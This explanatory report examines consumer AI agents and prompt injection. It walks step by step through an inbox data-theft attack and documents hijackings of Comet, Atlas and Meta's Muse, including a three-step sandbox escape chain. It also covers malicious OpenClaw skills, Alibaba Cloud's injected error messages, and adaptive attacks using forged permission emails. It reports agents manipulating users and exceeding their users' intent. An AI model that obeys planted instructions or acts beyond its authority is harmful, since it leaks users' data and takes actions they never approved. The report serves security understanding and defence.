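# Consumer AI agents: adoption ahead of security, and what closed such gaps before

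## What is a consumer AI agent, and how can a web page take it over?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send messages, buy things, delete files and browse the web as well as answer questions. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. A consumer agent is an AI agent that a private person uses with their own accounts, files or money, for example to sort their mail, fill in a form on a website or pay for shopping.

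Text that a consumer agent reads while working can take it over by making its model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Researchers described this security flaw, called prompt injection, in 2022 and 2023, before most of these products existed, but companies have still sold agents to millions of people. The early web, office documents that could carry programs, and cheap connected devices also spread widely before their makers secured them, and the repairs took years.

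### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only produces text. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software", which gives the model tools and lets it act at its own discretion. According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agents, an agent differs from a chatbot because it keeps information between exchanges, plans in several steps, calls outside services, and can act without a person approving each step. Its tools can give it extensive access to a user's life. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists a web browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive.

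*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the parts work together in OpenAI's programming agent, and an agent that reads mail runs the same loop. The software first assembles a prompt from the maker's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It converts the prompt into tokens (numbers that stand for words or pieces of words) and runs the model, which produces more tokens. These form either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as fetching a web page. If the model requests a tool call, the software makes the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and runs the model again on the entire prompt. This repeats until the model produces an answer, and a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

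Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the same loop as equations. The agent's memory at step *t* is

$$M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$$

where $O_t$ is what the agent observes, $Z_{t-1}$ is its previous reasoning, $E_{t-1}$ is the result of its last action, and $\mu$ is whatever procedure combines them. The model produces new reasoning $Z_t$ from this memory and the latest observation. It then draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on both:

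$$A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$$

The memory $M_t$ includes the user's request and any email from a stranger that the agent has opened. The equations have no separate term for text that the agent may read but must not obey, and a stranger's sentence in memory can affect every later action.

Makers do label the parts of a prompt. In OpenAI's system, as Bolin explains, each item in the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates how much weight it should have. Training can teach a model to respect these labels most of the time, but this is less reliable than a rule the software enforces.

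### Why text can act as a command

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then a leading OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to write something else. It still did so after Goodside added a warning about such tricks to the prompt. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with a much older attack on databases.

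That older attack, SQL injection, works on websites that build a database command by joining their own text to whatever a visitor has typed. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the data early and start a new command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Willison hoped for something similar in language models. OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for instructions and input, but injection through the input field worked on it too. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* to having no idea how to beat it reliably. By April 2023, Willison thought an equivalent of parameterised queries would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with existing models.

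David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. A database engine executes instructions and stores or compares data as separate operations, so a programmer can confine a visitor's text to the role of data. A language model performs a single operation on everything in its prompt, using the text so far to predict the next token, so a programmer can't confine the stranger's words in the same way. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure like the one for SQL injection.

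Telephone engineers once faced a similar problem. The old network carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tones could operate the switches. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how this ended in the 1980s, when a new standard moved the control signals to a separate channel. Web applications also depend on separation. Perplexity's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to NIST from a company that makes agents, calls strong separation of code and data the linchpin of defence against SQL injection and related attacks. Language models became useful partly because they lack this separation. Anyone can direct them in plain language, but emails and web pages also contain plain language.

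### Direct and indirect injection

Goodside's examples were direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker and types in the malicious text. The victim, if there is one, is usually the company running the service. People often confuse direct prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to break its maker's rules on what it may say. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as a problem that only embarrasses someone else.

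Indirect prompt injection is the kind that threatens users. The attacker places instructions in material that the agent will read while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and presented the first demonstrations. One of them used Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser. The researchers put instructions in a part of the page's code that browsers do not display. When a user asked the chatbot an innocent question, those instructions steered the conversation. In one session, a researcher posing as a journalist asked about the weather. The chatbot asked friendly questions about the journalist's work, obtained a name, and pressed the journalist to follow a link containing that name. The hidden text had set only the goal of persuading the user without arousing suspicion,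 and the model generated the tactics.

Greshake and colleagues also noticed that Bing Chat's filter, which ended a session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, did not stop the same prompts when they came from a web page. To test attacks by email, they used a mock assistant with invented messages, since real email assistants were barely on the market. They got it to forward an injection to everyone in its address book, as a computer worm would. These tests showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would succeed, and a variant aimed at programming assistants was fragile. Still, people now give real agents the same ability to read mail, send mail and look up contacts that the mock assistant had.

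Abdelnabi, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, has since questioned whether "instructions hidden in data" is the right description. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that openly asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. A good assistant should act on the email if the approval is real, but the same words are an attack if it is false. Perfectly separating instructions from data would therefore stop some attacks, but it would also stop the agent from doing much of what people want it for. This seems right for any agent with a broad task such as "deal with my mail". The argument is weaker when the user has asked only for a summary, because then no email should cause the agent to send anything.

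### An inbox, step by step

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) sketches an attack on a person who wants a summary. The account below adds the steps of the agent loop.

1. The attacker sends the user an email, for which an address is enough. Part of the message is text that the mail program does not show on screen but the agent's software still reads, and its wording resembles a task.
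2. The user asks the agent to go through the unread messages and summarise them.
3. The model requests a tool call to fetch the messages. The software adds them to the prompt, so that the user's request and the attacker's text now stand in one document.
4. The model runs on that document. If it treats the attacker's text as part of the job, it next requests the user's tax documents. The software checks whether the agent has permission to open them, and it does, because the user connected those files earlier.
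5. The contents join the prompt. The model requests an email to the attacker's address with the documents attached, and the mail service handles it like any other message from the account's owner.
6. The model writes the summary, which may well be accurate.

This attack requires neither a stolen password nor a bug in the mail program. Only the fourth step is uncertain, because a model's output varies from run to run and makers train their models to ignore such text. Some products also ask the user before they send anything. But in its own testing, OpenAI found an email that made its browser agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

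Willison calls the combination that makes this theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. In the example, these are the tax documents, the attacker's email and the ability to send mail. This theft fails if any one of them is missing. But one ordinary tool can give a consumer agent all three, as a mailbox does by holding private material, accepting text from anybody and sending messages anywhere. Willison points out that an agent can also leak a secret without sending a message, by loading an image from a web address that contains the secret.

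The trifecta tests for the risk of data theft, so an agent can pass it and still be dangerous. Sending the resignation letter didn't require access to private data, and neither would deleting files or paying a bill.

Security engineers call the general pattern a "confused deputy". *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the system could not tell on whose authority the compiler was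 acting.

In the inbox example, the agent is the deputy. It holds the user's authority over files and mail, and a stranger supplies the request. Hardy also notes that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the program an extra permission. This applies closely to agents. If a model can only summarise mail, a misleading email may cause it to produce a false summary. If the same model can also read the user's files and send mail, the same error could lead it to send a tax return to a stranger.

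Hardy's remedy does not carry over to AI agents. It was to make the program present a specific permission for each file it used, so that a user's request could use only that user's rights. That works when the program's code determines which request each action serves. In an agent, the model infers this from the text, including the attacker's text, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises limiting what they can do.

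### Hijacking, mistakes and ordinary flaws

An agent can also send a tax return to the wrong person with no attacker involved. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), written for an early browser agent, lists model mistakes separately from prompt injections. OpenAI later defined these mistakes as actions misaligned with the user's intent. Chatbots make errors too, but Arunkumar and colleagues write that once a model can change files or run code, its errors become "concrete failures rather than incorrect text".

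Ordinary software bugs can also cause harm. An agent is a program with logins, network connections and stored passwords, and any of these can have bugs. Li and colleagues cite one from early 2026 in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. In this type of bug, a malicious web page opens a connection to a program through the visitor's own browser, and the program accepts it without checking where it came from. This is a second way for a web page to take over an agent, and it does not depend on the model misreading anything. Programmers can fix the bug by adding the missing check, and users get the fix when they install the update.

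It is harder to tell a hijacking from a mistake. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause, which either falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to act or made an ordinary request. The user had asked the agent only for a summary, so it should have sent nothing. An agent running on Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of those without it, so most of the failures did not depend on deception. Newer models may do much better, so these rates are a poor guide to products on sale in late 2026. The overlap between mistakes and hijackings matters more than the rates, because an agent that doesn't reliably distinguish what its user has authorised is prone to both.

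The following sections focus mainly on hijacking through indirect prompt injection, because attackers change their methods to get around each fix. A model's mistakes do not adapt in this way, and software companies know how to repair ordinary flaws once they find them. The sections also cover mistakes and ordinary flaws when they cause the same data loss, meaning private information that leaves the user's control through the agent. A user whose tax return has gone to a stranger may be unable to find out whether hijacking, a mistake or an ordinary flaw was responsible.

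## How far has adoption run ahead of security, and what has gone wrong?

In mid-2025 consumer agents were mostly for paying subscribers. By October 2026 one had more than ten million downloads. Researchers found ways to hijack several of these products within days or weeks of release. There is much less evidence that criminals have done the same, and no regulator, insurer or agent maker appears to have published a figure for users' total losses.

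### The AI browsers of 2025

An AI browser is a web browser with an agent built in or added on. Because the agent works inside the browser, it can use the accounts its user is already logged in to there, such as mail, shops and perhaps a bank.

Perplexity launched its browser, Comet, on July 9, 2025. Sixteen days later, engineers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, told Perplexity that Comet was vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. They had hidden instructions in a comment on the discussion site Reddit. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted both the address and the code as a reply to the comment. Perplexity released a fix within days, but Brave found it incomplete. After publishing the attack on August 20, Brave reported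 that a later fix didn't fully stop it either. Brave had a commercial reason to criticise a rival, but Perplexity's attempts to fix the flaw are strong evidence that it existed.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas on October 21, 2025, and within about a day people were posting demonstrations of attacks on it. Most were harmless. In one, text in a shared document made the agent write something other than the summary its user wanted. The day after the launch, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem". Anthropic also warned its users, but it had limited the first release of Claude for Chrome, an agent that users add to Google's browser, to a trial for 1,000 paying subscribers in August 2025. It disclosed that 11.2% of the attacks in its own tests still succeeded with its defences on.

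In July 2026, any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar, according to research by the security firm Manifold described in *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's extension waited for a click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check whether a person had made the click, and another extension could fake one with six lines of code. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, and critical for people who had switched on "Act without asking", a mode in which Claude would do the reading silently.

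Manifold's finding is less alarming than an attack that needs only an email, because the attacker would first have to get a malicious extension into the victim's browser. The flaw is an ordinary software flaw rather than a prompt injection, but the agent made it worse because one forged click could give the attacker access to a person's mail, documents and diary.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw spread without a large company behind it. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025 under another name. In early 2026 it passed 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Stars work like bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one use, in which the agent watches a mailbox for security notices and sends a Telegram message when one names a product the agent's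 owner runs.

People who install OpenClaw themselves are also responsible for securing it, and many did not. At the end of January 2026, Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted more than 21,000 installations reachable from outside. The danger is somewhat smaller than that number suggests, because a reachable installation may still require a password. If it doesn't, a stranger can get access to whatever the owner has connected to it, without having to deceive the model.

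OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, addressed part of this problem. According to Pogorelec, the setup program now stops a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without authentication, before changing anything on the machine. This protects users who may not realize they are exposing it.

Other parts of the release still leave much of the security to the user. Setup begins by scanning the computer for the owner's existing AI accounts and keys. A new feature lets several people share a session, but the developers warn that its controls are not a security boundary. An incognito mode, off by default, keeps the conversation out of the normal transcript, but the model provider still receives every message, and the agent's tools can still write files and contact outside services. Pogorelec adds that the browser stores a limited, unencrypted copy of the transcript, which matters on a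 shared computer. The developers disclose most of these limits, but that helps only users who read and understand the disclosures.

### Muse's first forty days

Meta launched its agent Muse for adults on September 8, 2026, at first only in the United States, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). People give it instructions in its own app or through WhatsApp. It can send email, book travel, fill in forms and, in Meta's words, "negotiate on their behalf".

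The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Meta's Muse app had 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days. By October 1 the app had passed 5 million downloads and 3 million weekly users (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*). Within 40 days it had passed 10 million downloads in the United States, which only 11 other apps had ever done. Sensor Tower later estimated 10.2 million downloads in the United States and 10.9 million worldwide (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads*).

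Many of those people tried Muse and left. Sensor Tower estimated that 30% of US users came back seven days after installing it and 23% after fourteen, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Daily users reached 2.5 million on October 16, up 15% in a week but still less than a quarter of all downloads. The daily figure is a better guide than downloads to how many people had an agent working in their accounts on a given day, though it may be too low if Sensor Tower's estimate leaves out people who use Muse only through WhatsApp.

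Meta promoted Muse heavily. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse took 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first part of October, up from 23% in September. Meta could also promote Muse inside its other apps, which have 3.6 billion daily users according to Ammon News' *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026). People who came to Muse through an advertisement are less likely to know what prompt injection is than OpenClaw's early users, most of whom could install a program from its source code.

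Meta's engineers were still strengthening Muse's security shortly before the launch. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, in Meta's data centres. The virtual machine is supposed to keep the agent away from Meta's internal systems and other users. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the launch, engineers found several flaws that could have let an agent out. At least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive Meta databases. The matter went up to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and security teams worked nights and weekends.

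Three Meta executives wrote in an internal post on September 18 that "a sudden spike" in reported escapes had helped set off this work, which began on August 27 and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse was released to the public 12 days after the work began, so if the executives' description is accurate, some of it probably continued after the launch.

Koebler quotes an unnamed Meta employee who complained of "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. That is one person's account of colleagues' opinions, although Koebler also saw internal posts and security documents. Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch is not unusual, and it is better to find such flaws before release than after. The employee's more serious complaint is that teams had to produce fixes that would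 not delay the launch. Meta's spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

### Flaws found in Muse after launch

Meta released a Mac version of its Muse agent on September 17. With permission, it can read the user's files, messages, notes and calendar. Four days later Patrick Wardle, a security researcher formerly at the US National Security Agency, published a flaw in it. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) explains that malware already running on the Mac could change an undocumented setting to redirect the app's dictation traffic. The malware could then capture the token that controlled the agent, a digital key proving that the user had logged in. Wardle used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it.

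David Singleton, an executive in Meta's AI division, pointed out that attackers could not exploit this flaw remotely. Wardle replied that an attacker could gain the necessary foothold by tricking a user into pasting a command. Singleton was right that a Mac with malware on it is already compromised. But the malware needed no special permission from the operating system, and taking over Muse gave it access to a second device.

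Later that week, the news site The Information reported another flaw, which an outside researcher had submitted to Meta's bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws). The flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine and sensitive personal information, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). Meta's response included a clearer safety warning inside Muse, which can help careful users but does not itself fix the flaw.

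In October a problem with shared chats exposed real users' data. Each shared Muse conversation got its own web address, made from the conversation's title and a random code. When someone opens a shared link, their browser looks up the address in the internet's directory (DNS). Some companies archive these lookups so that investigators can trace attacks. The security firm Claroc searched one commercial archive for Muse's address and found more than 6,800 shared conversations without guessing any links. *Meta Muse* (2026), an article from the German AI site KIberblick, lists among them a loan application, an internal revenue analysis for a managing director, and a company's holiday schedule with employees' names.

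The people who shared these conversations wanted someone to read them, but presumably not everyone with access to an archive. The pages opened without a Meta login. Claroc reported the problem on October 8 and saw no evidence of malicious use, according to AiSeek's *Meta pauses Muse chat sharing; all 40 pages checked return errors* (2026). Meta then switched off sharing, and the 40 pages Claroc rechecked no longer opened. The titles may remain in the archives, where Meta can't delete them.

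The deepest break-in came from the security firm NebuSec, which published it on November 20. It began with a malicious web page that the agent opened. KIberblick's second *Meta Muse* article (2026) sets out three steps:

1. Muse has a built-in browser that it uses, among other things, to turn web pages into PDF files. A flaw in this browser let the malicious page run its own code inside the closed environment where the agent works.
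2. A program called Sentinel checks everything the agent sends out. It misclassified certain requests, so the researchers could send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server without any request for approval. They could also alter them.
3. A flaw in Linux, the operating system underneath, let the researchers out of the closed environment and gave them full control of the user's virtual machine. That put the stored passwords and access tokens for the user's other accounts within reach, along with Sentinel itself.

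The attack was a laboratory demonstration that stopped at that one virtual machine and did not reach other users. According to KIberblick, the researchers broke each layer separately, and none made up for the failure of the one before. That assessment seems fairer than NebuSec's claim that each of Muse's controls worked as designed, which is hard to reconcile with a checkpoint that misclassified traffic. KIberblick also reports that NebuSec said real users were not affected, but The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) notes that NebuSec's account does not address whether anyone accessed user data before the repairs.

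| Flaw in Muse | What an attacker needed | How long the repair took |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes from the virtual machine | A Muse account | Push began 12 days before launch |
| Mac app setting (Wardle) | Malware already on the Mac | Within a day of publication |
| Bug bounty report | Not public | Not known |
| Shared chats (Claroc) | Access to a DNS archive | Sharing off within 13 days of the report |
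| Three-step chain (NebuSec) | A web page that the agent opens | Before publication; time from report not known |

Muse had been available for 73 days when NebuSec published its chain. If the repairs were complete by then, as NebuSec says, users were exposed to the chain for at most 73 days. Meta has not publicly confirmed the repairs.

The known repairs were quick, and Meta deserves credit for that. But Wardle's flaw, the shared chats and NebuSec's chain were all ordinary software flaws. Indirect prompt injection still has no comparable repair, nearly four years after the Bing Chat demonstrations.

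Even without an attack, Muse can do things its users don't expect. Matt Robb, who was selling a keyboard in Toronto, had allowed Muse to answer messages on Facebook Marketplace without asking each time, EconoTimes reports. Muse arranged a pickup, but Robb had expected to confirm once more before a buyer came to the building. Singleton said Meta's review found no breach of privacy controls. That may well be correct, since Robb had given a general permission and Muse apparently acted within it. But Muse treated the permission as covering more than Robb expected.

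OpenAI introduced its own personal agents, called Dots, on September 29, three weeks after Muse's launch. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) has the subheading "Sure, seems safe" under a headline that says users will soon be able to control several of them.

### What criminals have done

The break-ins described so far were all by researchers or people showing that an attack was possible. The clearest case of criminals attacking users of a consumer agent is ClawHavoc, a campaign against OpenClaw.

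OpenClaw users can add skills, which are packages of instructions or code that give the agent a new ability. Many come from a public catalogue called ClawHub. In early 2026 the security firm Koi audited 2,857 skills there and found that 341, or about one in eight, were malicious. Nearly all of these belonged to a single campaign called ClawHavoc. Antiy, a Chinese security company, later counted 1,184 malicious skills, but the catalogue had grown by then, so the share that were malicious may not have risen.

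Many of the ClawHavoc skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency price trackers. Users who followed the instructions first installed another program, which stole their passwords. Criminals have long hidden password-stealing programs in free downloads, and ClawHub's catalogue gave them access to people who expected to install things. The attack worked mainly by deceiving the user, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection might not have stopped it.

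ClawHavoc therefore shows that criminals will follow users to a new product, but it provides little evidence of how often they hijack agents through web pages or emails. The audits also counted skills without establishing how many people installed them or what those people lost.

In a December 2026 case, the instructions put in front of working agents came from a well-known company. Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider of computing services, offers a program that lets developers manage their accounts with typed commands. A developer with the username ZengLeiPro was running it through an AI agent. After about an hour of normal use, ordinary queries began to fail, and some error messages contained a long block of English text addressed to the agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists the requested information, none of which was related to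 the queries. It included the computer's login name and internet address, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and limits.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed on December 2 that it had sent the text. It described the messages as a security measure against suspected automated abuse and said a high rate of requests had triggered them. It said it would use the details only for security, and promised to stop returning such measures as prompts and to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use. The request rate does not fully explain the messages, because ZengLeiPro found that a single request could produce the text if it carried the exact identifying label of Alibaba's program. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The earlier hour of heavy use may have marked ZengLeiPro's setup in some way, but nobody has established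 this.

ZengLeiPro did not supply the information, and there is no sign that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. The method was indirect prompt injection, though the company may have had a sincere defensive purpose and the tool was for developers.

The episode also exposes a weakness in the common advice to let agents read only trusted sources. ZengLeiPro checked the connection and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own address. A certificate shows where a message came from but, as The Hacker News points out, it does not show that the instructions inside are safe to follow.

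### What consumers have lost

Nobody seems to have measured total consumer losses from hijacked agents. Claroc's search showed that Muse's sharing links exposed thousands of real conversations, but not that anyone misused them. ClawHavoc very probably led to stolen passwords, because the software was made to steal them and the skills were publicly available, but there is no reliable count of victims. None of the demonstrations against Comet, Atlas, Claude for Chrome or Muse includes a documented sum of money taken from a user.

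This lack of figures has practical causes. A victim who sees an unfamiliar payment or a locked account, perhaps weeks later, has no obvious way to connect it to a web page that an agent read. A bank would probably record the case as ordinary card or account fraud. If a malicious skill installed a password stealer, the loss looks like one from any other malware infection. The best evidence is probably in the agent makers' records of what their agents read and did, which outsiders can't examine.

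The lack of reports of widespread theft is reasonable evidence that hijacking is not yet common, because millions of people have used these products and a wave of emptied accounts would have been hard to hide. It is weaker evidence that hijacking will stay uncommon, because Muse has been available for less than three months and the number of people worth attacking has grown quickly in that time. It is also better evidence about stolen money, which people notice, than about a copied tax return or private conversation, whose theft they may never notice.

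## Can prompt injection be fixed, and how much do present defences stop?

Criminals may be leaving consumer agents alone because hijacking them is hard, or because older kinds of fraud still pay better. Agent makers can make hijacking harder, but no available defence stops every prompt injection. The strongest models of 2026 resist many attacks that worked in 2025, and makers also add controls outside the model that limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

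The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, calls these two kinds of defence probabilistic and deterministic. Probabilistic controls make an attack less likely to succeed, for example by screening text for suspicious instructions. Deterministic controls are fixed limits that software enforces regardless of what the model produces, such as a rule on which internet addresses an agent can reach.

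### Training and screening

Developers train a model on examples of attacks until it usually ignores the planted text and continues the user's task. Some also train it to give its standing instructions priority over anything from a third party. Separate models called classifiers then check the incoming text, the agent's output or its model's internal activity for signs of an attack.

This screening can help a great deal. Anthropic tested its browser agent with an automated attacker that adapted its methods and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded without added safeguards. Anthropic's older safeguards lowered that only to 7.6%, but its improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* notes that a rate of about 1% against such an attacker is still a meaningful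 risk.

Classifiers have more trouble with attacks that look like ordinary correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers had used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and mentions in passing that the assistant has full authorisation to process employee profiles. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails. According to OpenAI, systems that screen incoming text usually miss such attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie and the systems often lack the necessary context.

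Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier on their 8,400 paired business emails, half of which falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to act. They measured each version's probability of ranking a random email with the false claim above a random one without it. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59, where random guessing would score 0.5.

The test was severe because the classifiers saw only the email, and the right response depended on what the user had asked for. The result is little evidence about cruder attacks, many of which classifiers may still catch.

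Training can also have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested SecAlign, a version of the open model Llama 3.3 with extra training against prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, SecAlign replied to 88.2% of the emails containing a false claim of authority, while the original model replied to 54.0%. On a separate set of 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign warned the user about 54.6% of them and the original about 89.8%. These results show that a model can learn to ignore familiar attacks without getting better at judging what its user has authorised. They don't show that training fails in general, because SecAlign is one research model and not a recent one.

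### Attack success rates in 2026

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. It depends on the attacker's skill, the number of attempts and what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

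Later models did much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, says the model's largest safety gains as an agent were in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. It also reports that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

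| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, Anthropic's adaptive attacker | 100 per environment | 8.0% alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Programming | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% (57.1% at 200 with safeguards) |
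| Opus 4.8 | Programming | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Programming | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The Gray Swan figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports rates as high as 92% for rival models of the time. The programming figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from an analysis by the agency Digital Applied (2026) of Anthropic's system card.

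Rows from different tests are not directly comparable. Opus 4.6 scored 0% in programming and the later Opus 4.8 scored 2.09%, probably because Anthropic's test had become harder. The trend is clearest where one test covers several models. In Gray Swan's test, for example, the rate fell from 5.5% to 2.0%.

Zero failures in 129 scenarios is impressive, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would still produce no failures at least one time in twenty. They can't really be a random sample, because the attacks that matter most haven't been invented yet.

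Anthropic has since released more models, and its card for Mythos 5.1 also covers prompt injection. Muse and OpenAI's Dots run on their makers' own models, so their rates could be much higher or lower than any in the table. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 better resisted direct prompt injection in OpenAI's tests, but the main risk to consumers is indirect injection.

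### When the attacker knows the defence

Researchers often test their own defences on a fixed set of known attacks. A real attacker can study a defence and design an attack to beat it, which is called an adaptive attack.

In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which used adaptive attacks to test 12 recently published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The attacks were developed using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A low reported success rate may therefore show only that nobody had yet tried hard to beat the defence.

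Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found the same pattern in May 2026 with newer models. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to attack an email assistant that ran on the same model, and let the attacker read the assistant's standing instructions. The attacker wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a reply when the user had asked only for reading tasks. After each failure it received feedback and tried again, up to 15 times in each of three runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases across 150 scenarios. Ordinary emails with a false claim of authority had succeeded in only one scenario in 150 (0.67%).

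The attacker's first email worked 61.4% of the time, so it usually didn't need its extra attempts. It usually forged an earlier message in which the user gave permission, and the assistant treated the forgery as the user's own words. The best emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models. Of these, 92.6% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against the newer GPT-5.4.

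Two features of the experiment make its result less alarming. An attack counted as successful if the assistant sent any email it should not have sent, which is often far less serious than sending someone's tax return. The assistant also had no outside check on what it sent, whereas consumer products such as Muse have one. The result is still a reason not to rely on the model's judgement alone, because the same assistant looked almost perfectly safe until the attacker adapted.

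### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells nothing about the next. The probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. An attacker who can try 100 times would more likely than not succeed against an agent that resists 99% of attacks.

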